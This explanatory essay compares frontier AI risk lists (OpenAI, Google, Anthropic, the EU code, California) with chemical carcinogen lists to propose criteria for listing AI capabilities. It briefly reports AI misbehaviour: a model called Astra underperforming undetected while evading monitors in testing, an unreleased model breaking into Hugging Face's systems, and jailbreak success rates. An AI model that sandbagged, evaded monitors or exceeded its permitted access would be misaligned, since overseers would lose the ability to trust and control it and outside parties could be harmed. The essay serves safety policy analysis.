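# Criteria for Adding, Keeping and Removing Capabilities on Frontier AI Risk Lists

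## What a risk list does and why its entries matter

Companies that build the most capable AI models keep short lists of capabilities that could cause very great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some laws and official codes now contain similar lists. Developers test for a listed capability before they release a model, and hold the model back if the capability is strong and the safeguards are weak. Anyone who proposes adding or removing a capability has to defend the choice to the engineers whose work it will delay and to the people who could get hurt if it is wrong.

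AI risk lists are only a few years old, so there is little experience with them to draw on. Public bodies, though, have kept lists of carcinogens and other dangerous chemicals since the 1970s, and have argued over what belongs on them for just as long. Here, a *risk list* is the set of capabilities or risks that a developer's framework or a law singles out for testing and safeguards. An *entry* is one item on that list, or one substance on a chemical list.

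### What listing triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows in some detail how a risk list works. It is the second version of a policy that OpenAI first published in December 2023. The main list has three entries, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. A capability must meet five criteria to get onto this list, including that the harm would be severe and that existing tools could not already cause it.

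For each entry, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm. It then derives two *capability thresholds* from the threat model, High and Critical, which are the levels at which safeguards become mandatory. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans a release.

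Before any of this takes effect, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every frontier model it plans to release. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can use slower methods, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the capability. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they are meant to show what a determined attacker could get from it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI then publishes the scope of the testing, the evaluations for each entry and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model above the High threshold, it also publishes information about the safeguards.

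The cybersecurity entry faced its hardest test so far on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard. With the level still uncertain, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools. No law seems to have forced the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who described OpenAI's notice to the administration as voluntary.

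OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in further testing, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Because of these results, the company rated Astra Critical on September 1. It released the model two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The entry therefore restricted access and delayed the release by some weeks, but did not stop it.

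The same three entries were still in force that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a public report on the next pair of models, has a chapter on each entry. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Only the larger model, Astra, reached High for self-improvement. Publishing these ratings gives outsiders who doubt them specific claims to dispute.

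Some developers also keep a *watch list* of candidates that they study but that do not yet trigger the full duties of listing. OpenAI calls its version Research Categories. Its 2025 framework had five, including nuclear and radiological capabilities and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these categories, and to share findings where feasible. These duties are lighter, but not always trivial. If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it will find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

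A capability on neither tier may still get attention. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms less severe than those its framework addresses, and it can train a model to refuse certain requests, or investigate misuse, without listing the capability. But nobody has set a level at which release must wait, and nobody has to test for the capability, so it can grow substantially before anyone measures it. Outsiders also get no regular report from which they might notice the growth.

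Listing a risk does not guarantee all this either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, names four risks. It sets out graded tiers for three of them (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control). The fourth, harmful manipulation, has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". Anyone who proposes an entry should therefore specify the duties that come with it, since listing a risk may change very little by itself.

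### Hazard, exposure and risk

Arguments about risk lists often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by "risk". In the preamble to its evaluations, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure (IARC, 2019). The agency thought this distinction important enough to rename its series of evaluations in 2019, replacing "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" in the title with "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

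*Hazard* is the capacity of a substance or capability to cause harm under some conditions, even if those conditions are rare. *Exposure* is how much of the hazard reaches people. This means the dose of a chemical, or who has access to an AI capability, how widely they use it and which safeguards are missing. *Risk* is the probability and size of harm, given the hazard and the exposure.

An invented example shows how much hazard and risk can differ. Suppose that a million people take in two substances every day, and that the chance of cancer rises linearly with the dose of each.

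| | Substance A | Substance B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime chance of cancer per milligram a day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average daily dose | 0.001 mg | 10 mg |
| Resulting chance per person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cases in a million people | 1 | 100 |

Milligram for milligram, A is a hundred times as potent as B, but people take in ten thousand times as much B, so B causes a hundred times as many cases. A therefore ranks first by potency and B ranks first by expected cases, and both rankings are arithmetically correct. If the list records only what can cause cancer, both substances belong on it, regardless of the figures in the table.

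AI testing also separates hazard from risk. OpenAI measures something close to pure hazard when it evaluates a version of a model that almost never refuses, and it estimates risk when it goes on to assess the safeguards. Astra was a greater hazard than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also worked to reduce the exposure. On a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Whether the risk went up or down also depends on how much more damage a successful request can now do and how many people try.

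A developer can change the exposure to an AI capability in an afternoon by opening access or loosening a filter, and the next model may change the hazard. With chemicals, potency doesn't change while regulators deliberate, and dose usually changes slowly.

### The chemical lists and their legal force

Six chemical schemes supply most of the comparisons here, and they differ greatly in what follows from an entry.

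Two of them restrict nothing directly. The IARC Monographs, which began in the early 1970s, assess how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer in humans. IARC makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, which it leaves to governments. Congress requires the federal health department to publish the US Report on Carcinogens, which lists substances as either known to be human carcinogens or reasonably anticipated to be. The report sets no limits itself, but other rules refer to it.

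California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, creates legal duties for businesses. The state publishes a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless the exposure is low enough to be exempt, and they may not discharge significant amounts of it into sources of drinking water. Some chemicals are listed because of how IARC classified them, so a classification with no legal force of its own can lead to a legal duty to warn.

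The EU's regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) requires suppliers to classify their substances by hazard and label them accordingly. For many substances, the EU has fixed a classification that every supplier must use. Other EU laws restrict substances in certain classes, so reclassifying a substance can rule out entire uses of it.

The last two lists are American and cover pollution. In 1990 Congress wrote a list of nearly 190 hazardous air pollutants into the Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency must set emission standards for their major industrial sources. The Toxics Release Inventory, created by a 1986 law, relies on publicity. Facilities that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much they release, but listing does not cap releases.

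OpenAI's main list most resembles the air-pollutant list, because crossing a threshold triggers controls on a model. Its watch list has less force and is mainly a programme of study. Getting an entry right matters more when more consequences follow from it automatically.

### Two ways to be wrong

A list can include an unnecessary entry, either because the capability could not cause the harm in question or because the extra duties prevent nothing. It can also omit a necessary one, and that error harms different people than the first.

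A needless entry burdens the developer first. The cybersecurity entry was needed, but the burden it created gives an idea of what a mistaken one could waste. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run the models. It also reports that the new security standards greatly burdened and delayed the company's research. Entries can burden users too. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Every entry also takes evaluators' time away from other entries. Critics of California's Proposition 65 have long complained of a related effect, that warnings have become so common that people stop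 reading them.

When a developer's risk list omits a dangerous capability, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. No clear example from AI exists yet, but an incident in the summer of 2026 comes close. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list at the time, so the company had misjudged a listed capability rather than omitted one, but the harm still fell on another company. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used on released products, but had not applied to this model, would have prevented the breach.

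This split affects how people judge a proposed entry, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that safeguards for a capability cost 1 unit, and that they would avert 100 units of harm if the danger is real. Listing is then worth it whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 100. Now suppose that only 2 of those 100 units would fall on the developer. A developer that counted nothing but its own losses would want a chance of better than 1 in 2 before it agreed to the entry. It could be entirely honest about the evidence and still demand far too much of it. (Lawsuits, lost reputation and plain conscience all narrow the gap, by amounts that are hard to estimate.)

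A needless entry is also easier to notice than a missing one. It annoys identifiable people, who know the cause and complain. People harmed because an entry is missing may never trace the harm to its cause, especially if it is spread thinly over a large population or takes years to appear, as cancers often do. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common on a list.

Developers can choose which error they would rather risk. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, and so accepted the chance of a false alarm, which would have meant a few weeks of partial delay. Developers can also hedge with a watch list, which keeps a doubtful candidate under study with a fraction of the burden, but gives little protection if the danger proves real before the study ends.

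Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, fair or unfair. It is the main test case because list-makers have reached opposite decisions on it. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added the narrower risk of harmful manipulation that September, and the EU's code requires developers to assess that risk. Persuasion is also hard to judge on the merits because the harm may consist of a great many small changes of mind, with no single identifiable event. The decision therefore depends largely on whether the list-maker looks at the hazard or the exposure.

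## Choosing between a list of hazards and a list of risks

A list of hazards includes capabilities that could cause great harm, while a list of risks includes those that probably will, given who has access to them and how they use them. Whoever draws up the list has to choose between the two first, because the later tests depend on that choice. A dangerous capability with excellent safeguards belongs on a list of hazards, but it belongs on a list of risks only if harm is still probable despite them.

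IARC lists hazards and groups them only by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer in humans. Group 1 agents cause cancer, Group 2A agents probably do, and Group 2B agents possibly do. The groups don't indicate how many cancers an agent causes, or at what dose. IARC can place an agent that causes a handful of cancers a year in a higher group than one that causes thousands, because scientists have studied the first agent better.

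IARC lists agents even where the risk looks low, because small exposures may be widespread and because exposure levels in many populations are unknown. Estimating the effects of doses lower than those studied is outside its working groups' remit. Still, IARC's preamble calls for some action to protect public health to follow a listing, either directly or after others have assessed the risk.

IARC's advisory groups still consider exposure when they recommend agents for review, and IARC reviews a new agent only if people could come into contact with it. Once the review begins, low exposure cannot keep the agent out of Group 1.

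According to *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*, an exposure is a hazard if it carries any risk of the harm in any circumstances. A list of hazards can therefore get long. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* counts 562 agents on IARC's list, with 135 in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B. A list this long is workable for IARC because it restricts nothing directly. OpenAI's main list, by contrast, has three entries, and any of them can hold up a release.

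### Processed meat and tobacco

In 2015 IARC put processed meat, such as bacon and hot dogs, in Group 1 alongside tobacco and asbestos. Some news reports took this to mean that eating bacon was as bad as smoking. Kana Wu, a member of the working group that made the decision, tried to correct them in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. The studies the group reviewed suggested that each 50 grams of processed meat a day, about one hot dog, raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. For an average person, this raises the lifetime risk from about 5% to about 6%. By comparison, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about twenty.

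A British study from 2020 gives a similar picture in absolute numbers. As Patrick and Johnson (2024), in *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami*, explain, researchers followed half a million adults for almost seven years. Among those who ate less than 11 grams of red and processed meat a day, 45 in every 10,000 developed bowel cancer. An average of 79 grams a day added 14 cases per 10,000. (This figure covers both kinds of meat, so the effect of processed meat alone must be estimated separately.)

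To get from the risk for one person to the harm in a population, one also has to know how many people are exposed. Brown, Rumgay and colleagues (2018), in *The fraction of cancer attributable to modifiable risk factors*, did this for the United Kingdom. In its simplest form, with a single level of exposure, their formula is

share of cases caused = (p × e) / (1 + p × e)

where *p* is the share of people exposed and *e* is the extra risk they run, relative to everyone else. If smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by twenty, *e* is 19. With 20% of people smoking, *p* × *e* is 3.8, and smoking causes 3.8/4.8, or 79%, of lung cancers. If only 5% smoke, the share falls to 49%. For processed meat *e* is 0.18 at 50 grams a day, so even if half the population ate that much, it would cause only about 8% of colorectal cancers. The exposure shares here are invented, but they show why a hazard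 classification cannot settle the size of the harm: it contains neither number.

The estimates differ widely. The worldwide figures in the last row come from *Global, regional, and national burden of cancers attributable to tobacco smoking* and *Distributions and Trends of the Global Burden of Colorectal Cancer*.

| | Tobacco smoking | Processed meat |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk for an exposed person | About 20 times the risk of lung cancer | 18% more colorectal cancer per 50 g a day |
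| Share of UK cancer cases, 2015 | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| Number of UK cancer cases, 2015 | 54,271 | 5,352 |
| Cancer deaths worldwide, 2019 | About 2.5 million | 33,928 (colorectal only) |

Tobacco causes about ten times as many cancers as processed meat in the UK, and over seventy times as many cancer deaths worldwide. The second ratio is larger partly because death rates from processed meat tend to be higher in richer countries. Both are in Group 1 because there is strong evidence that each causes cancer.

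IARC classifies only hazards, but it also told the public about the size of the risk from processed meat. In IARC's *What is the outcome of the Volume 114 evaluation?*, Kurt Straif, who headed the Monographs programme, compared the size of the risk to that of lung cancer from passive smoking. In the announcement carried by UICC, an international union of cancer organisations, he said that the risk to an individual was small but that the number of people eating processed meat made it important for public health. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026), published eleven years after the classification, says that a guideline on how much to eat is still in development.

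### Two verdicts on aspartame

On July 14, 2023, two expert bodies published assessments of aspartame, a sweetener used in many diet drinks. IARC classified it in Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic to humans, because of limited evidence linking it to a type of liver cancer. JECFA, the joint committee on food additives of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, reaffirmed that people can safely consume up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day.

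IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) converts the daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight into cans of diet drink. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms may take in 2,800 milligrams a day. A can contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so this adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. The same arithmetic gives a child of 20 kilograms 800 milligrams, or about three to four cans. Committees normally set an acceptable intake far below the highest dose that had no ill effect in studies, so exceeding these amounts would not necessarily cause harm.

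The two bodies read the science fairly similarly. JECFA found the evidence of a link to cancer in humans "not convincing", while IARC called it "limited". But according to the joint release, IARC generally uses Group 2B when the human evidence is limited and not convincing, or when there is convincing evidence only in animals. Both bodies wanted better studies. They worked from much the same doubtful evidence, but IARC assigned a hazard category while JECFA gave an acceptable daily intake.

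The dose is more useful to consumers, while the label is more useful to people deciding what to study next. At least one regulator relied on the dose. In Food Standards Australia New Zealand's *Media statement on aspartame* (2023), its chief executive called the reaffirmed limit good news for consumers. But JECFA could set a dose only because aspartame had been in use since the 1980s and the committee had already assessed it twice. Nobody has comparable data for a new AI capability. A list-maker who insisted on a full risk assessment before adding a capability would often have to wait until people had been using it for years.

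### Where other laws bring exposure in

California's Proposition 65 lists chemicals by hazard and considers exposure afterwards. A business does not have to warn about a listed carcinogen if the exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people exposed at that level over a 70-year lifetime. For chemicals that harm reproduction, the exemption applies if the exposure is at least a thousand times lower than a level with no observable effect. The business must show that it qualifies. For many chemicals, the state publishes a daily amount that is low enough to qualify, so businesses don't have to calculate one.

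The two invented substances in the earlier table show how this works. Substance A gives one person in 1,000 cancer for each milligram a day, so its exemption ends at 0.01 milligrams a day. People take in 0.001 milligrams. Substance B is a hundred times weaker, so its exemption ends at 1 milligram a day, but people take in 10 milligrams. If each dose came from a single product, the seller of B would have to warn and the seller of A would not, although both substances would be on the list. If people began taking in a hundred times as much A, its seller would have to start warning without any new decision about the listing.

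In practice, many businesses print needless warnings despite the exemption. A business that relies on it may have to defend its exposure estimates in court against private plaintiffs, who can keep a quarter of any civil penalty. Printing a warning is usually cheaper. For example, roasting coffee beans creates acrylamide, a listed chemical, and in 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had failed to prove they were exempt. IARC had already reviewed coffee drinking itself and found it not classifiable as a cause of cancer. The state had to write a special rule, which took effect in 2019, to exempt coffee from the warnings.

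The incentive to over-warn is clear, but it is harder to tell how much damage the extra warnings do. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, argue that people lose respect for a system that puts too many chemicals in its worst category. They support this by citing the American Cancer Society's page on Proposition 65 labels, but they don't measure what people do when they see a warning. Counting needless warnings also misses a benefit, which is that some companies change their products to avoid having to print one. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their caramel colouring reformulated for this reason in 2012.

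AI developers would have the opposite incentive, to escape the duties by showing low exposure, because delaying a model costs far more than printing a label. If AI lists copy California's exemption, someone other than the developer should check the exposure estimate.

The EU's CLP regulation also classifies by hazard, and other laws set the consequences. Its top categories for carcinogens are 1A (known) and 1B (presumed). The EU's pesticide law bars active substances in either category, except where human exposure is negligible. Boobis and colleagues object that manufacturers must still submit exposure data and a risk assessment for each use, even though the hazard category may already have determined the outcome. They give the example of vitamin A, which is essential to life at low doses but would be banned under a rule based only on hazard, because it can cause birth defects at high doses.

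The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires regulators to consider exposure when they judge a chemical's risk. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency has had to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", meaning the intended, known or reasonably foreseen ways of making, processing, distributing, using and disposing of it. The agency therefore cannot conclude that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk merely because it can cause cancer. But evaluations are slow. The law allows three years for each one, plus six months if necessary, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period.

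### The case against hazard lists

Boobis and colleagues want regulators to stop classifying carcinogens by hazard alone. They are ten toxicologists, several retired from the Environmental Protection Agency and one employed by the pesticide maker Syngenta. They trace hazard lists to a 1970s belief that chemicals are either carcinogens or non-carcinogens. If that were true, regulators could find the carcinogens, get rid of them and prevent a large share of cancers.

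In animal tests, laboratories gave rodents the highest doses they could tolerate, to avoid missing any hazard. About half of all chemicals tested this way caused tumours. So did about 60% of the medicines tested, including widely used drugs for cholesterol and stomach acid that regulators consider safe for people. The doses needed to cause cancer can differ ten-million-fold within a single hazard category, which is how processed meat came to be in the same category as sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon. Boobis and colleagues add that nobody ever withdraws hazard warnings, and that some are issued after regulators have already completed a fuller assessment.

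The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, makes a related complaint in *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks*. It argues that an IARC classification sets off policy and commercial decisions around the world even if the risk from the substance is "infinitesimal". The council's members would gain from fewer listings, but it makes a valid point about IARC's 2019 decision to abolish Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". The most favorable classification an agent can now receive is "not classifiable". A hazard list that has no way to record that something looks safe will tend to prolong suspicion of it.

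Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC answered Boobis and colleagues in a 2017 letter, which Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* summarises. They wrote that the critics had confused the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political task of managing risks. They called demanding a full risk assessment before anyone acts "a political stance, not a scientific one". The critics replied that IARC's process encourages governments to skip the risk assessment. They accepted that hazard classification might be useful for poorly tested chemicals, but wanted IARC to leave well-studied, regulated ones alone. The Food Packaging Forum points out that the critics did not say who should decide which chemicals are well studied.

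Part of the reply is hard to dispute, because a risk assessment needs a hazard to assess. When Brown and colleagues calculated how many British cancers each cause accounted for, they included a cause only if IARC or the World Cancer Research Fund had already found strong evidence that it caused that type of cancer. The risk figures above for tobacco and processed meat therefore relied on existing hazard lists.

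Exposure also changes while the hazard stays the same. Between 1990 and 2019, the worldwide age-adjusted rate of cancer deaths from smoking fell by 23%. The worldwide rate from processed meat also fell, but the rate rose in low- and middle-income regions. A list based on current risk would have to track these changes in each region, whereas a hazard list needs to change only when the evidence about the agent changes. Risk estimates are also easier to dispute. According to the Food Packaging Forum, ChemSec, an environmental organisation that campaigns for safer chemicals, has warned that calls for more data can delay decisions and that the result of a risk assessment depends on the data put into it.

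Some disputes that seem to be about hazard versus risk are disagreements about evidence. In 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Both bodies were assessing hazard, so switching from hazards to risks would not have reconciled them. In 2016, a joint UN committee on pesticide residues found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet, which is compatible with either conclusion about hazard.

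A less drastic proposal is to keep the hazard groups but reword the labels. *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* suggests listing "excessive solar radiation" instead of "solar radiation", and "excessive consumption of red meat" instead of "red meat". This would probably prevent some misleading headlines. But "excessive" implies that a moderate amount is safe, and WHO says the data on meat were not sufficient to conclude whether any safe level exists.

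The dispute continues in Schachtman (2026), a critique of IARC that devotes a chapter to the difference between a hazard and a risk. The parties would disagree much less if they first agreed on what a listing should trigger. A hazard finding is a good reason to investigate, and often to warn, but a poor reason for an automatic ban, because the benefits of a ban depend on exposure. Even Boobis and colleagues would accept hazard lists as a quick, preliminary way to set priorities.

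### Capability as hazard, deployment as exposure

For AI misuse, the distinction can be written as a product. Expected harm per year is roughly

attempts at misuse × share that get past the safeguards × chance that a helped attempt succeeds × harm from a success

The first two factors measure exposure, and the capability mainly affects the last two. If the danger is that a model does harm unprompted, the number of tasks it carries out replaces the number of misuse attempts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes a tiger in a cage as a hazard with negligible risk. A capable model behind strict safeguards is similar, except that its developer can change the safeguards at any time and sometimes sells access without them.

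The factors can combine in different ways. Help with a biological weapon might matter even if only a few people ever sought it, because one success could kill so many. Persuasion looks more like processed meat, which has a small effect on each of a very large number of people. It would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by the harm from a single use, but might rank much higher if that harm were multiplied by the number of users. The comparison with meat is limited because changes of mind, unlike cases of cancer, can partly cancel out if rival campaigns push people in opposite directions.

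### Whether safeguards should count

Counting safeguards when deciding whether to list a capability can end the duty to maintain those safeguards. Suppose a capability would cause 1,000 units of harm a year without safeguards, safeguards stop 95% of it, and the list includes only capabilities that cause more than 100 units. Counting the safeguards leaves 50 units, so the capability comes off the list and the developer no longer has to maintain them. If the developer then drops the safeguards to save computing power, the harm returns to 1,000 units, and nobody may notice for some time because nobody has to test for the capability any more.

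US chemical regulators have faced the same problem with protective equipment such as gloves and respirators. In early evaluations under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency often assumed that workers wore suitable equipment. In 2021 it announced that it would drop this assumption, since some workplaces lack the equipment or use it badly. In 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to take protective equipment into account again. Whether a chemical passes or fails can therefore depend on what the agency assumes about workers' use of the equipment.

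AI safeguards are at least as uncertain as masks. Astra refused far more often than its predecessor, but 8.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks still succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 83% chance in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because a developer might ban the account after the third one, or a trick that works once might keep working for everyone. But the calculation shows that a high refusal rate may give little protection against a persistent attacker.

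Developers can also withdraw a safeguard or fail to apply it, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. A risk estimate based on the company's released products would have been wrong for that model.

A list that takes a company's safeguards into account describes the danger only while the company controls the model. The company most clearly loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the company cannot monitor it, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The company cannot recall the copies. Theft of the weights would have much the same result.

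For these reasons, a developer's safeguards should affect whether a model is released but not whether a capability is listed. OpenAI already does something close to this by testing a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. Developers would still have an incentive to build good safeguards, because better safeguards would let them release models sooner, but they could not use them to get a capability removed from the list.

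Ignoring exposure altogether would be a mistake. If hazard were the only test, nearly every general ability of a language model would qualify for the list, since somebody could use a translation or a well-written letter to do harm. Some limits on exposure also lie outside the developer's control and remain when a filter fails. A would-be bioterrorist, for example, still needs materials and somewhere to work, however helpful the model is. List-makers can reasonably count such obstacles, provided they check from time to time that the obstacles still exist.

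Access and scale of use are harder to place, because they depend partly on the developer and partly on demand. TSCA's phrase "reasonably foreseen" is a sensible guide. A company that limits a model to a few hundred testers in March may offer it to everyone in June, so the list-maker should consider the wider audience from the start. This matters most for persuasion, where the number of people reached may account for most of the harm. OpenAI's argument that manipulation is best handled after deployment relies on watching actual use, which can be measured only after people have been exposed.

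## The tests that current frontier lists apply

Few list-makers explain how they decide what belongs on their lists. OpenAI is one of the exceptions, because it publishes criteria for its main list. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these:

- *Plausible*: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm in the area.
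- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- *Severe*: the area contains a plausible threat model that would create severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, existing tools and resources (for example, those available in 2021) cannot bring about the outcome as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
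- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

A candidate that falls short can still go on the watch list if it could cause or contribute to severe harm.

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published about two months earlier, partly informed these criteria. Meta had four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added "measurable". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes how Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and maps the pathways that could lead to them. OpenAI instead starts with an area of capability and asks whether it could lead to a severe outcome.

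Requiring a capability to meet all five criteria reduces needless entries but increases omissions, because each added criterion can only shorten the list. Suppose that each criterion wrongly rejects one real danger in ten, and that these mistakes are independent. Together, the five would reject 41% of real dangers (1 − 0.9⁵). A harmless capability with an even chance of passing each criterion would pass all five only 3% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes overlap because a poorly understood capability tends to fail several criteria at once.

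The 2025 criteria still apply. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but no replacement had appeared by early December. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it gave Astra that rating on September 1, it used the 2025 definition almost word for word. The rewrite may not change what is on the list, since OpenAI's August announcement discussed monitoring, alignment and security throughout training but did not mention the criteria for listing.

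### Other ways onto a list

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives two sets of characteristics for identifying them.

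The essential characteristics come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and have effects that can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The Act counts harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole as an impact on the market.

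The contributing characteristics strengthen the case that a risk qualifies, but no particular one is required. Signatories consider whether the risk grows as a model becomes more capable or reaches more people, whether it could materialise faster than anyone can respond, and whether it could set off other risks. They also consider whether the harm would be hard to reverse and whether a few people could cause a disproportionate amount of it.

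California's test is in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Because of the oversight condition, an attack on a power grid can count if the model acts by itself, but seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directs the model step by step.

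The Californian law also gives developers a reason to keep the voluntary part of their lists short. As Stelling and colleagues note, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so making fewer promises reduces its exposure to fines.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, relies more on judgement. Google considers a wide range of risks and lists the domains where early research suggests significant or severe harm is most likely. For each domain, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm that way. Google doesn't define "severe" numerically. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, which so far covers CBRN weapons and misalignment. Google calls the thresholds in this tier Tracked Capability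 Levels. They trigger lighter duties than OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research. This version also moved away from the company's earlier promises to pause unilaterally, which affects the response to a listed capability more than the choice of which capabilities to list.

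| List | Entries | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with a lower tier for "significant"; no figures |
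| Anthropic, version 3 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated research | No overall figure |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others that the developer identifies | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure |
| California | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in a single incident |

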